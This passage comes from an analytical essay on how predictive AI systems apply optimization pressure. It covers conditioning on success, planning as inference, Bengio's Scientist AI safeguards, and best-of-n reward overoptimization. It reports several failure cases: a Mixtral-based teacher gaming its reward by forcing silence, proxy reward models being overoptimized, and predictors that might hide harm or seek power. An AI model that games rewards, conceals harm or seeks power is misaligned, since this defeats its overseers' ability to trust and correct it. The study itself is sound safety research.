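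As an illustration, suppose *W* is one in a million for this cinema. One plan in a million is to bribe an inspector to shut the rival multiplex, and it works half the time. All the other plans are honest and work one time in two million. A plain draw would propose bribery once in a million answers. A draw conditioned on success would propose it half the time, because bribery and the honest plans contribute equally to the successes. The single query applies about 20 bits of selection without an argmax.

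Those 20 bits don't all go to the plan. For any plan that could work,

log₂(1/*W*) = log₂(*w(a)*/*W*) + log₂(1/*w(a)*).

The first term on the right is the shift towards the plan, and the second is the luck the plan still needs. For bribery, the shift is 19 bits. Bribery works half the time, so it needs one more bit of luck.

How many of the bits are luck depends on what the system knows. Suppose a safe has a six-digit code, and someone asks for a code that opened it. A system that knows nothing about the code gives each of the million codes the same chance, so the draw is a guess and all 20 bits are luck. If the system learned the code from its training data, it gives that code all the probability. None of the 20 bits are luck, and the draw gives the same answer every time, as argmax would. The same question therefore exerts more optimization pressure when the system knows more.

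The condition can also be that an answer is in the top fraction *q* by some score. Then *w(a)* is 1 for the answers in that fraction and 0 for the rest, *W* equals *q*, and the draw is exactly the one a quantilizer makes. The bound on expected harm also holds for other conditions, with 1/*W* in place of 1/*q*. But a quantilizer's designer sets *q* in advance, whereas here the difficulty of the goal determines *W*, and the person asking usually doesn't know its value.

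*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses decision transformers, which give the user more control. A decision transformer predicts the reward first and then the output that earns it, so a user can fill in the reward she wants. The paper describes this as effectively using the model as a quantilizer. The added control can also make things worse, because a careless user can ask for a reward far above any in the model's training data.

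### Planning as inference

People were planning by conditioning on a goal well before chatbots existed. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) describes the basic method of fixing the starting and goal states and inferring what happened in between. Hagai Attias proposed planning by probabilistic inference in 2003, and Matthew Botvinick and Marc Toussaint discussed it in 2012 as an account of how brains plan.

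Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, extends the method to goals that can be met to different degrees. He adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step for "this step was optimal", which is true with probability e^reward, where rewards are zero or negative. The planner then conditions on all of these variables being true. If the result of each action is certain and all action sequences are equally likely beforehand, the resulting probability of a sequence is proportional to e raised to its total reward.

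For example, three plans with rewards of 0, −1 and −2 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If we multiply all the rewards by ten, the first plan's probability rises to 99.995%. The planner still draws at random, but it almost always draws the plan with the highest reward, which is the one argmax would choose.

Levine also shows that when the results of actions are certain, drawing this way maximizes expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. So a random draw can be the exact solution to an optimization problem. Training with a KL penalty also weights answers exponentially by reward, so Hubinger and colleagues count it as another way of conditioning a predictor.

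### Plans that worked by luck

Conditioning on success selects for good luck as well as good plans. Suppose doctors give a useless drug mainly to patients who are mildly ill. Half of all patients are mild cases and half are severe, and the drug goes to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. Mild cases recover 90% of the time and severe cases 30%, with or without the drug. If a system draws a patient's treatment on the condition that the patient recovered, it draws the drug 65% of the time, even though only half of all patients took it.

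Intervening on the treatment, as a randomized trial does, removes this error. If a coin flip had determined who got the drug, 60% of patients would have recovered in each group, and the system would name the drug half the time.

Luck can also affect the outcome after the planner has chosen. Suppose a cautious action always loses 3 points, while a gamble loses nothing one time in ten and 100 points otherwise. Levine's formula gives the cautious action a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05. It gives the gamble about 0.1, almost all of it from the case where the gamble loses nothing. If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, the planner gambles 67% of the time, even though the gamble loses 90 points on average.

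*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this problem optimistic inference. Levine explains that the calculation treats the agent as though it could influence chance events as well as its own actions. His remedy is to hold the probabilities of chance events at their real values and change only the action probabilities. The gamble's weight then falls to e⁻⁹⁰, so the planner almost never takes it. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead draws whole policies with probabilities that depend on their expected return, so good and bad luck average out before the weighting.

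An all-or-nothing goal does not reward gambling in this way, because each plan's weight is then its actual chance of success. If each action also has only one possible result, conditioning on success gives optimal choices, according to *What type of inference is planning?* (2024). When results are uncertain, it can still do much worse than the best plan. Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses the common practice of training a model to imitate the actions in its successful runs. Imitating those actions doesn't reproduce any luck that helped the runs succeed.

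In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the original policy picks each equally often. The better option accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so imitating them raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better option would raise it to 50.5%. Keeping only the successful runs discards half of all runs, which is 1 bit of selection, but raises the better option's log probability by only about 0.014 bits, so almost all of the selection is for luck.

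Russo proves that exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate, provided the imitator sees everything the original policy acted on. The drug example breaks this condition if the doctors could see how ill each patient was and the system could not. He also proves that the relative improvement in the success rate equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one, so if the policy barely changes, the success rate has improved little.

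The theorem is reassuring about performance but not about side effects, since it concerns only the success rate. A plan that works 60% of the time and bankrupts the cinema when it fails still gets more weight than an equally common plan that works 50% of the time and fails harmlessly.

### Choosing what to condition on

Hubinger and colleagues ask how people could get useful work out of a powerful predictor by choosing its conditions carefully. They treat a language model as a predictor of documents, and a prompt as the condition that a certain text exists. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote an article explaining that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, which suggests a specialist research group wrote it, the model wrote a report presented as a full solution.

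That condition produces a document that claims to solve the problem, but the document may not be the model's best attempt. Hubinger and colleagues point out that users can condition only on observations that could appear in the model's data. The cinema owner can condition on a report that every seat was full, but not on the seats being full. Suppose that one plan in a million works and earns such a report, while ten in a million fail and earn one anyway. Then 91% of the plans she draws, given the report, are failures. If she sets a harder goal and false reports stay as common, that percentage rises.

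Demanding conditions also make unusual explanations more likely. An exceptionally strong game of chess would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a predictor asked for extraordinary research will predict that a dangerous AI wrote it. They argue that asking for more always means conditioning on something less likely, which adds to this risk. They see more promise in modest conditions, such as a researcher being in a good mood and well rested. If one day in ten is like that, the condition supplies only about 3.3 bits.

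The condition can be something nobody wants. One proposed example is a nuclear war that leaves some safety researchers alive and working, since we would only need to read what they wrote. The selection comes from how improbable the condition is and which answers tend to go with it, not from any attempt by the predictor to bring the condition about.

### Does power-seeking require a maximizer?

An answer that serves its stated goal could still involve gaining power that nobody meant to grant. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that being retargetable is enough to make a decision procedure tend to seek power, even if it doesn't maximize exactly. A procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

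They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. A maximizer therefore stays alive for four of the six goals, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

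The theorem generalizes this count. Let B be a set of outcomes that require staying alive, and let A be a set of outcomes that do not. Suppose that whenever the settings favour A, *n* rearrangements of them favour B, and that these rearrangements never produce the same settings twice. Then at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that several procedures have this tendency when B contains *n* copies of A:

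- maximizing expected value, and also minimizing it
- drawing outcomes with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, as in Levine's planner
- drawing at random from all outcomes above a threshold
- best-of-*n*, if the draws come from a uniform distribution
- quantilizing, if the base distribution is uniform

A more general theorem covers every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected values of the options. Drawing a plan conditional on its success is such a procedure if all plans are equally likely beforehand, because each plan's probability then depends only on the plans' chances of success.

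Real predictors don't start from uniform distributions, and the base distribution strongly affects the result. Suppose the base distribution for Pac-Man gives death 98% and each fruit 1%. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 then dies at least 96% of the time under all six assignments of values, so the tendency to survive disappears. With *q* = 1%, it always takes the highest-valued outcome, so it again survives in four of the six assignments. A base distribution of human plans in which power grabs are rare could give similar protection, but only if the question isn't too demanding.

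The theorem also establishes less about motives than its title might suggest. It covers even a uniform blind draw, which has no goal and still survives two-thirds of the time. It also counts every rearrangement of the values equally, although people ask for only a few of the possible goals. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. But retargetability seems hard to avoid in a system that answers questions. If it can produce a plan for whatever goal a user names, the user can retarget it by asking a different question.

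### "Will this drug work?" and "Which drug would work?"

Defenders of the Scientist AI can reply that its main questions name no goal. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of asking whether a drug will effectively treat a lung disease. That question doesn't tell the Predictor to assume the drug works.

The question does require causal knowledge, because it asks what would happen if doctors gave the drug. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an online essay, objects that a system can't learn this from data without taking actions or making causal assumptions. A commenter replies that such assumptions are often easy to find, since people usually use causal language correctly. If the objection is right, the Predictor may give a wrong probability, as in the example of the useless drug, but this factual error wouldn't bring a goal into the question.

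Factual questions have conditions too, some of them very improbable. A laboratory result might have had one chance in a million beforehand, so conditioning on it also shifts probabilities by up to 20 bits. But the result has already happened, so taking it into account is simply learning. Conditioning on "the plan worked", which has not happened, shifts the answers towards what the person asking would like to be true.

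One way to tell the two kinds of question apart is to reverse the goal. If the probability that a drug will work is 30%, the probability that it will fail is 70%, so either answer gives the same information. But "Which drug would work?" and "Which drug would fail?" call for different drugs. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the second kind of question is retargetable.

The amount of choosing involved in answering "Which drug would work?" depends on the list of candidates and on how the system answers. Suppose there are 1,000 drugs, of which ten each have a 60% chance of working and the rest each have a 1% chance.

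| How the system answers | Chance that it names one of the ten | Chance that the named drug works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draws a drug from the list at random | 1% | 1.6% |
| Draws a drug on the condition that it works | 38% | 23% |
| Names the drug most likely to work | 100% | 60% |

The conditional draw makes each of the ten promising drugs about 38 times as likely as a blind pick would, an increase of 5.2 bits. That much selection may be acceptable if all 1,000 drugs are licensed medicines with known side effects. A system could also report all 1,000 probabilities, each an answer to a factual question, and leave the choice to a doctor.

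The limit largely disappears when the list of possible answers is open-ended. "Which molecule would work?" covers an enormous number of candidates, and "How can cancer be cured?" covers any sequence of actions someone could write down. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that an answer to the cancer question could include building an AI agent to find the cure. This requires only that such plans make up a large share of the plans the system expects to succeed, even if the system doesn't have the goal of creating an agent.

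The Predictor can't take that question directly because it only judges statements. But a user could put the goal into the context, for example by giving "doctors can cure this cancer by 2040" as the context and "the cure came from an AI agent" as the statement. Even if the Predictor gave honest probabilities, a system in which another component proposed cures in proportion to them would be doing planning as inference. Fornasiere and colleagues want to restrict which questions the public can ask, while Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the Predictor.

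## What if the distribution already contains answers shaped by goals?

An answer may serve a goal that nobody put into the question, because the question may be about someone who has goals. Suppose someone asks a system trained on the games of strong Go players what such a player would do next. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) estimated that about one move in a hundred is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and that a player needs about a hundred such moves to win. Random moves would therefore win with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. A system that draws its moves from an accurate forecast of a strong player wins about as often as that player does.

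Drawing from the forecast applies no optimization pressure, because the forecast is the base distribution against which that pressure is measured. Measured against random moves, the same play shows about 660 bits of optimization. The draw reproduces the optimization that the players supplied by trying to win.

A draw also passes on the mistakes of the people in the data. If a player finds the right move 90% of the time and her errors are scattered over many other moves, a draw from an accurate forecast of her play is wrong 10% of the time, which only matches her skill. Always choosing the most probable move would be right every time, so this method can produce stronger play than anyone's in the data.

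### Predicting authors who have goals

Language models learn from documents written by all kinds of people, including flatterers and fraudsters. Bengio and colleagues mention self-preservation as one drive a model may pick up by imitating human text.

A prompt could usually have come from many different authors. Drawing a continuation is mathematically the same as drawing an author from the posterior over possible authors, then drawing what that author would write. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fraudster wrote the opening of an investment newsletter. About 1% of the continuations will then be a fraudster's work, as skilful as the frauds in the training data. Drawing at random doesn't increase that share, but a rule that picked the most persuasive continuation might choose the fraudster's work nearly every time.

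The author may also be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor asked for extraordinary research will attribute it to a dangerous AI system. This can happen without such a request if the prompt is already excellent. Suppose AI systems write 2% of research papers, and the prompt is a half-finished paper as good as one in 100 AI papers or one in 10,000 human papers. The probability that an AI wrote it is then 67%. If some of those AI systems have aims of their own, those aims will shape some of the continuations.

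A developer could avoid this by training a model only to imitate particular people, but Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect such a model to become more capable than those people. A predictor can go further by predicting that more capable people will exist under some condition and writing what they would write. Unfortunately, this ability to extrapolate to unfamiliar authors extends to AI authors as well.

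### Recording who said what

Bengio and colleagues want to keep speakers' goals out of the Predictor's answers by first processing the training data, a step they call contextualization. Software marks direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as factual. It turns nearly everything else into a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain place and time. For example, a claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ becomes the statement that the FAQ made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

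Suppose we think a bank has an 80% chance of being sound, and then its director says that it is. Directors of sound banks always say this, and directors of unsound banks say it 95% of the time. A model that continues an interview with the director would write "the bank is sound" 99% of the time. A contextualized predictor would also give 99% to the statement that the director will say so. But once he has said it, the predictor would give only 81% to the statement that the bank is sound, because his words are almost no evidence. (These figures are illustrative.)

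Most training data record what people said, so the system might rarely practise judging whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever the system explains why somebody said *x*, the possible explanations include "*x* is true". Training then makes the system assign a probability to *x* itself. They expect facts to be good explanations because one fact, such as a compound's toxicity, can account for many reports, but they present this as an assumption that developers should test.

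Contextualization separates a claim from the person who made it, but the model can still predict what that person would write. Bengio and colleagues argue that the processed data keep all the information needed for ordinary next-word prediction. Someone could therefore ask how likely a particular fraudster is to have written each possible next word, draw a word from those probabilities, and repeat. The Predictor would answer honestly at every step, and the result would still be a fraudulent newsletter. Such text comes only from questions about what somebody would write, so the protection depends on whether the Scaffold allows those questions.

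*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the related objection that training on human data brings back a model that can play a malicious character. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents, but deny that this makes the posterior an agent. If the data suggested that there was a hidden agent, an honest posterior would assign a high probability to the harm that agent might do. The Scaffold would then withhold more answers.

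This defence works only if "*x* is true" keeps its ordinary meaning. If it gradually came to mean "experts would say *x*", the system would again be predicting what speakers say. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named this kind of drift. He had arguments against it but could not rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the system's statements mean what they would mean to an ordinary language model.

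### When training rewards answers for their effects

Training can also add goals that no author had. As we saw, rewarding answers under a KL penalty weights them exponentially by reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best distribution under this rule as

*s(a)* = *p(a)* exp(*r(a)*) / *Z*,

where *r(a)* is the reward, measured relative to the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

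Suppose the reward for naming one of the newspaper's films is the number of extra tickets the arts cinema sells, in hundreds. The documentary's reward is 3, which multiplies its weight by about 20, and the other films' rewards are close to zero. Training raises the probability that the system names the documentary from 12.5% to 73%. The system still draws at random, which adds no pressure relative to its new distribution. But training has already applied about 2.5 bits of pressure towards the documentary relative to the original distribution, and sampling can't undo that.

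Consequence invariance is meant to prevent such a shift. It covers the actual, predicted and desired effects of answers. It also rules out some practices that look harmless. Suppose developers save several versions of the bank forecaster, publish forecasts from each, and keep the most accurate one. The version that always prints "run" is right 95% of the time, so they would keep it, even though it causes the most bank runs. The designers do allow observations made after release to be used as data in a later training run.

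They also give a formal definition, which uses relabelling. Suppose an umpire will toss a fair coin next week. We can swap heads and tails in every possible future without changing the past or any prior probability. If a training process favours predictors whose answers lead to heads, then after the swap it would have to favour different predictors. A consequence-invariant process must treat the original and relabelled cases alike, for every rearrangement of possible worlds that preserves the past and the prior. A predictor *Q* is itself invariant if

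*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*σy* | *σx*)

for every such rearrangement *σ*, where *σx* and *σy* are the relabelled statements. The exact posterior passes this test, but so does a useless predictor that always says 50%. Bengio and colleagues impose the requirement on training rather than on every partly trained network, because such networks will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

The main example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and the real probability matches the announcement, except that it always stays between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is self-consistent, so the predictor can choose among them to steer the counter and still be accurate.

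Under a uniform prior over announcements, a predictor that is invariant to swapping left and right must give a step right from +5 the same probability as a step left from −5. To drive the counter to +10 from every position, a predictor would have to announce 75% at both +5 and −5. An invariant predictor can't do this, because if it announces 75% at +5, it must announce 25% at −5. It could still steer the counter toward either +10 or −10, ending up near each equally often. The rule therefore prevents a preference between mirror images but still allows some steering.

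Bengio and colleagues state two limits on this protection. It doesn't cover a target that is its own mirror image, so an invariant predictor may hold the counter at 0. Its strength also depends on how many relabellings turn the harmful outcome into separate, equally likely alternatives that the system's language can describe, and they don't analyse how many exist in realistic cases. Heads has an obvious counterpart, but an equally likely counterpart of "the company gives the AI more computers" is much harder to identify. They also concede that the requirement is difficult to verify from a system's outputs.

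### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training without rewards for effects might still produce a dangerous network by accident. Bengio and colleagues fix a particular harm and call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, with its safety checks, raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing no answers. They then group predictors by their training loss, which measures how far each is from the exact posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training raises the share within any group. At every step of training,

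probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Because the share in each group is at most *C* × *R*, the average over the groups is too. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

This resembles the quantilizer bound, with *C* in place of the cap on the density ratio. But a quantilizer's designer sets the cap, whereas *C* depends on how training behaves. Bengio and colleagues assume that *C* is finite and argue that it should be small, because no training signal points towards dangerous networks.

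They argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to miss the danger in 100 replies to each user. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In his talk, Bengio used the Go calculation to make a similar point about how rare strongly goal-directed predictors are.

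Rarity isn't enough by itself, so the argument also needs the claim about *C*. Networks that predict strong Go players are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training on game records finds them because the data favour them. The estimate of *R* also depends on whether the errors share a cause. If one random network in a million had a single defect that produced all 10,000 errors, *R* would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if harmful errors line up with the ways networks of similar loss most easily differ.

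Nobody can currently compute *C* or *R* directly. A search for dangerous networks could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. The definition of danger also relies on the exact posterior's estimate of harm, so it misses hazards that the data don't reveal. Even for a perfectly trained Predictor, the designers have to assume that the safety checks are adequate over a long series of releases, because many small risks could add up. For readers who doubt the assumption about *C*, they offer a weaker result: with enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior and inherits whatever safety the posterior has. That result does not cover the networks that training passes through on the way.

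### Staying close to a predictor of people

Errors in a predictor matter more when another system optimizes against it. Developers who use a KL penalty hope that the trained model will do only things people would do, because its base model predicts human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this hope can fail even if the people are trustworthy.

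Suppose an operator never opens a certain valve. A predictor trained on limited observations of her can't rule out that she will, so it gives opening the valve a 1% probability. The KL divergence from the operator to the predictor, which training reduces, is only 0.01 nats. If a second system copies the predictor, the divergence from that system to the predictor is zero, but the divergence from it to the operator is infinite, because it sometimes opens the valve and she never does.

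The main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves the prior probability for each extra bit of program length. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave. Write a second one that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward as well as it can.
2. The two hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, so no existing data can count against the second.
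3. The second program is longer by *k* bits, which describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. Its probability is therefore at least 1/2ᵏ of the first one's.
4. This holds for every hypothesis, so the predictor gives pursuing the reward after the event a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. A system that switches to this behaviour adds at most *k* bits of divergence in total, however long it continues.

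More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly with the data than any computable function that tends to infinity. But the theorem doesn't show that every limit fails. A program that searches for good actions would probably take hundreds of bits or more, and a system with a smaller allowance couldn't switch this way.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and the researchers trained an agent with Mixtral as its base model to play the teacher. They rewarded the agent when a separate model rated the student's replies as positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent's total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

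With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies earned half the maximum reward because they counted as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't force silence every time, but it still used almost all of its allowance to make silence more likely. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

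A limit of 10 nats lets a system always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of teachers. The experiment covers one task and a handful of runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also doesn't confirm that high-reward behaviour is generally simple, since silence would be simple whatever reward it received.

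Such behaviour would rarely appear in plain draws from Mixtral, so the result doesn't count against drawing. It shows that the improbable parts of a predictor's distribution may have little to do with people, and that later optimization can select answers from them.

The result also gives a reason to doubt the independence assumption in the chatbot calculation. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so one simple pattern could cover many replies while adding little divergence. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the 20-nat limit, the teacher was silent in a larger share of its turns. The Scientist AI's Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it couldn't pick up a pattern in quite this way, but one simple rule in its weights could have a similar effect.

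Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the person for help. Suppose three hypotheses give opening the valve probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2%, and leaving it shut 100%, 99% and 98%. The model never opens the valve, leaves it shut 98% of the time and asks for help the other 2%.

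If the set includes the true description of the operator, the model never gives an action more probability than she does, so a system that stays close to the model must stay at least as close to her. Requests for help become rare over time. Cohen and colleagues could not test such a model because nobody yet knows how to compute one efficiently. They also expect this approach to limit how far a system can surpass people.

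The Scientist AI's Predictor aims at the full Bayesian posterior rather than this cautious version. The full posterior suits a system that estimates harm, because it leaves some probability on unfamiliar dangers, which makes the Scaffold more likely to withhold an answer. But when another system uses the same probabilities to decide which actions are allowed, any probability left on an unfamiliar action makes that action easier to take.

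### Can a predictor stay free of goals?

Some critics think the line between predicting and acting is less sharp than the Scientist AI requires. An AI that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it rates highest. Defenders reply that a truthful rating passes the test we applied to the documentary, because it stays the same whether or not anyone plays the move. This reply is convincing for questions of fact, but less so when someone asks what code to put in a robot and then runs the answer.

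Another objection is that a pure predictor may need more computation to reach the same ability as a system that learns from the results of its actions. If it needs far more, the extra computation might itself make agent-like behaviour more likely. Experiments would probably be needed to find out whether this effect is larger than the effect of learning from results.

Training might also produce a network with a hidden process that gives plausible explanations while understating harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process must either show up in the Explainer's statements or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which is the case their bound addresses. They admit that a network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.

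In his talk, Bengio settles for a one-sided guarantee. The system may fail to report something it has learned, but if it confidently labels a statement true or false, we can rely on the label. If it isn't sure whether an action is harmful, people should not take the action. He derives the guarantee for the limit as data and computation grow indefinitely, so we can't use it to work out how often a particular trained system would be confidently wrong.

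## What happens when users redraw and keep the answer they like?

Users can't change a predictor's distribution, but they can draw from it again. A user who keeps drawing until she gets an answer she likes is ranking the answers by her own goals. The procedure as a whole therefore includes a choice, even though the predictor has no goals and only draws answers.

In the four-film example, the newspaper's editor likes the thriller, which the system names one time in eight. If she redraws until she gets it, she needs eight draws on average. The owner of the arts cinema also needs eight on average to get the documentary. Each ends up with the answer that argmax selection by her own score would have given, at the same 3 bits of optimization pressure.

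### Redrawing until the answer is "yes"

Suppose a homeowner asks whether she can safely take out a wall, and the system assigns "yes" a probability of 10% and draws its answer from that distribution. If she keeps asking until it says "yes", she needs ten draws on average, and 22 draws give her a 90% chance of at least one "yes". She is certain to get a "yes" eventually, whatever the wall is like, so she learns nothing about the wall from getting one.

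A single draw carries information. Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to "yes, the wall is safe to remove" for half of all walls and 10% for the other half, and these probabilities are accurate. If the first draw is "yes", the chance that the wall is safe to remove rises from 50% to 82%. If the homeowner redraws until she gets "yes" and shows her builder only that reply, he should still put the chance at 50%. She could have learned a lot by counting the replies she discarded. If she got two "no"s before the "yes", for example, the chance that the wall is safe is only 18%.

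A system that reports a stable probability replies "10%" however often the homeowner asks, so she can't get an answer she likes better by repeating the question. She can still reword it, and a trained network's estimates may vary with the wording. If they scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and she keeps the highest of ten, it will be about 18% on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the homeowner doing the selecting, and it misleads her, though much less than a "yes" would.

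People who want an essay, a plan or a program still need candidates to choose from. A person might compare five or ten by hand, while software can run best-of-*n* on thousands, using a reward model to score them. Most of the measurements come from this automated version.

### Selecting with an imperfect judge

The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then ran best-of-*n*, using the proxy's score to choose an answer, and checked that answer's gold score.

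The gold score first rose with *n* and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, the gain in gold score was close to

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it at *n* = 60,000. It implies that the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and has disappeared at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For instance, if quality peaked at 2 nats, or about 19 draws, the whole gain would be gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 draws.

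Under the usual assumptions, the optimizer's curse alone would not reverse the gain, so the researchers attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of typical answers, and then give extremely long ones even higher scores. The problem was less severe with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. Using a larger model to write the answers raised their quality but hardly changed the divergence at which quality peaked.

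The cap on the density ratio also helps explain why more draws can hurt. Best-of-*n* makes any answer at most *n* times as likely, so it multiplies the judge's average squared error by at most *n*. The average size of the error on selected answers can therefore grow by a factor of up to √*n*. A judge that is typically off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be off by 0.5 on average on answers selected from 100 draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that losses of roughly this size occur in the worst case.

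Its experiments show that the benefit of best-of-*n* depends heavily on the reward model that picks the answer. With 8,192 draws per question from the small language model Phi-3-Mini, picking with the weakest of four reward models left accuracy on school mathematics problems 5.6% below that of a single draw, while picking with the strongest raised it by 13.1%. The cautious rule proposed in the same paper raised accuracy by 0.9% with the weakest reward model, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest, it gained slightly less than best-of-*n*.

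### Newer measurements and remedies

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured larger losses. They drew up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with the same weak reward model, OASST. Their remedy, caution, trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the reward. They also tried ignoring the reward and picking the answer with the smallest error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

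| Test | Reward only, best result at any *n* | Reward only, *n* = 512 | Reward and caution, *n* = 512 | Caution only, *n* = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution helped on all three tests, although Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K questions. On the two harder tests, however, selection worked best without the reward model, so the results there reflect how poorly the reward model judged answers as much as the effect of caution.

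Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found that such failures are less common with a wider range of judges. They start from the fact that best-of-*n* depends only on how the judge ranks the answers, and mostly on the very top of the ranking. At *n* = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1%. Let *Q(u)* be the average true quality of answers that beat a fraction *u* of the others. The average quality of the selected answer is then

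∫ *Q(u)* *n u*ⁿ⁻¹ *du*, for *u* from 0 to 1.

As *n* grows, this average gives more weight to values of *u* near 1. If *Q* never falls, more draws never hurt. If *Q* rises to a peak and then falls, the quality of the selected answer also rises and then falls as *n* grows. A judge can therefore rank most answers well and still be dangerous to select with, because its errors may all be among the answers it ranks highest.

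Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a programming task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. These six included a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so using a large reward model doesn't rule this out. In the worst case, choosing the top-scoring program lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points.

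They propose testing a judge on questions with known answers and limiting *n* where its top-ranked answers turn out badly. On held-out questions, the limits raised accuracy in the six bad combinations by 9.2 points compared with always drawing 32 answers. A softer rule that favours high-ranked answers without always taking the top one did about equally well. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also tried soft selection, for models that turn images and instructions into actions. Moderate softening improved the results, but no single setting was best on both measures under every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

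Testing with a few draws can't show that taking many is safe. If a judge's mistakes are all in the top 0.1% of its ranking, 32 draws will include an answer from that range about 3% of the time, so a developer who tested with 32 would see almost nothing wrong. With 1,000 draws, the chance rises to 63%.

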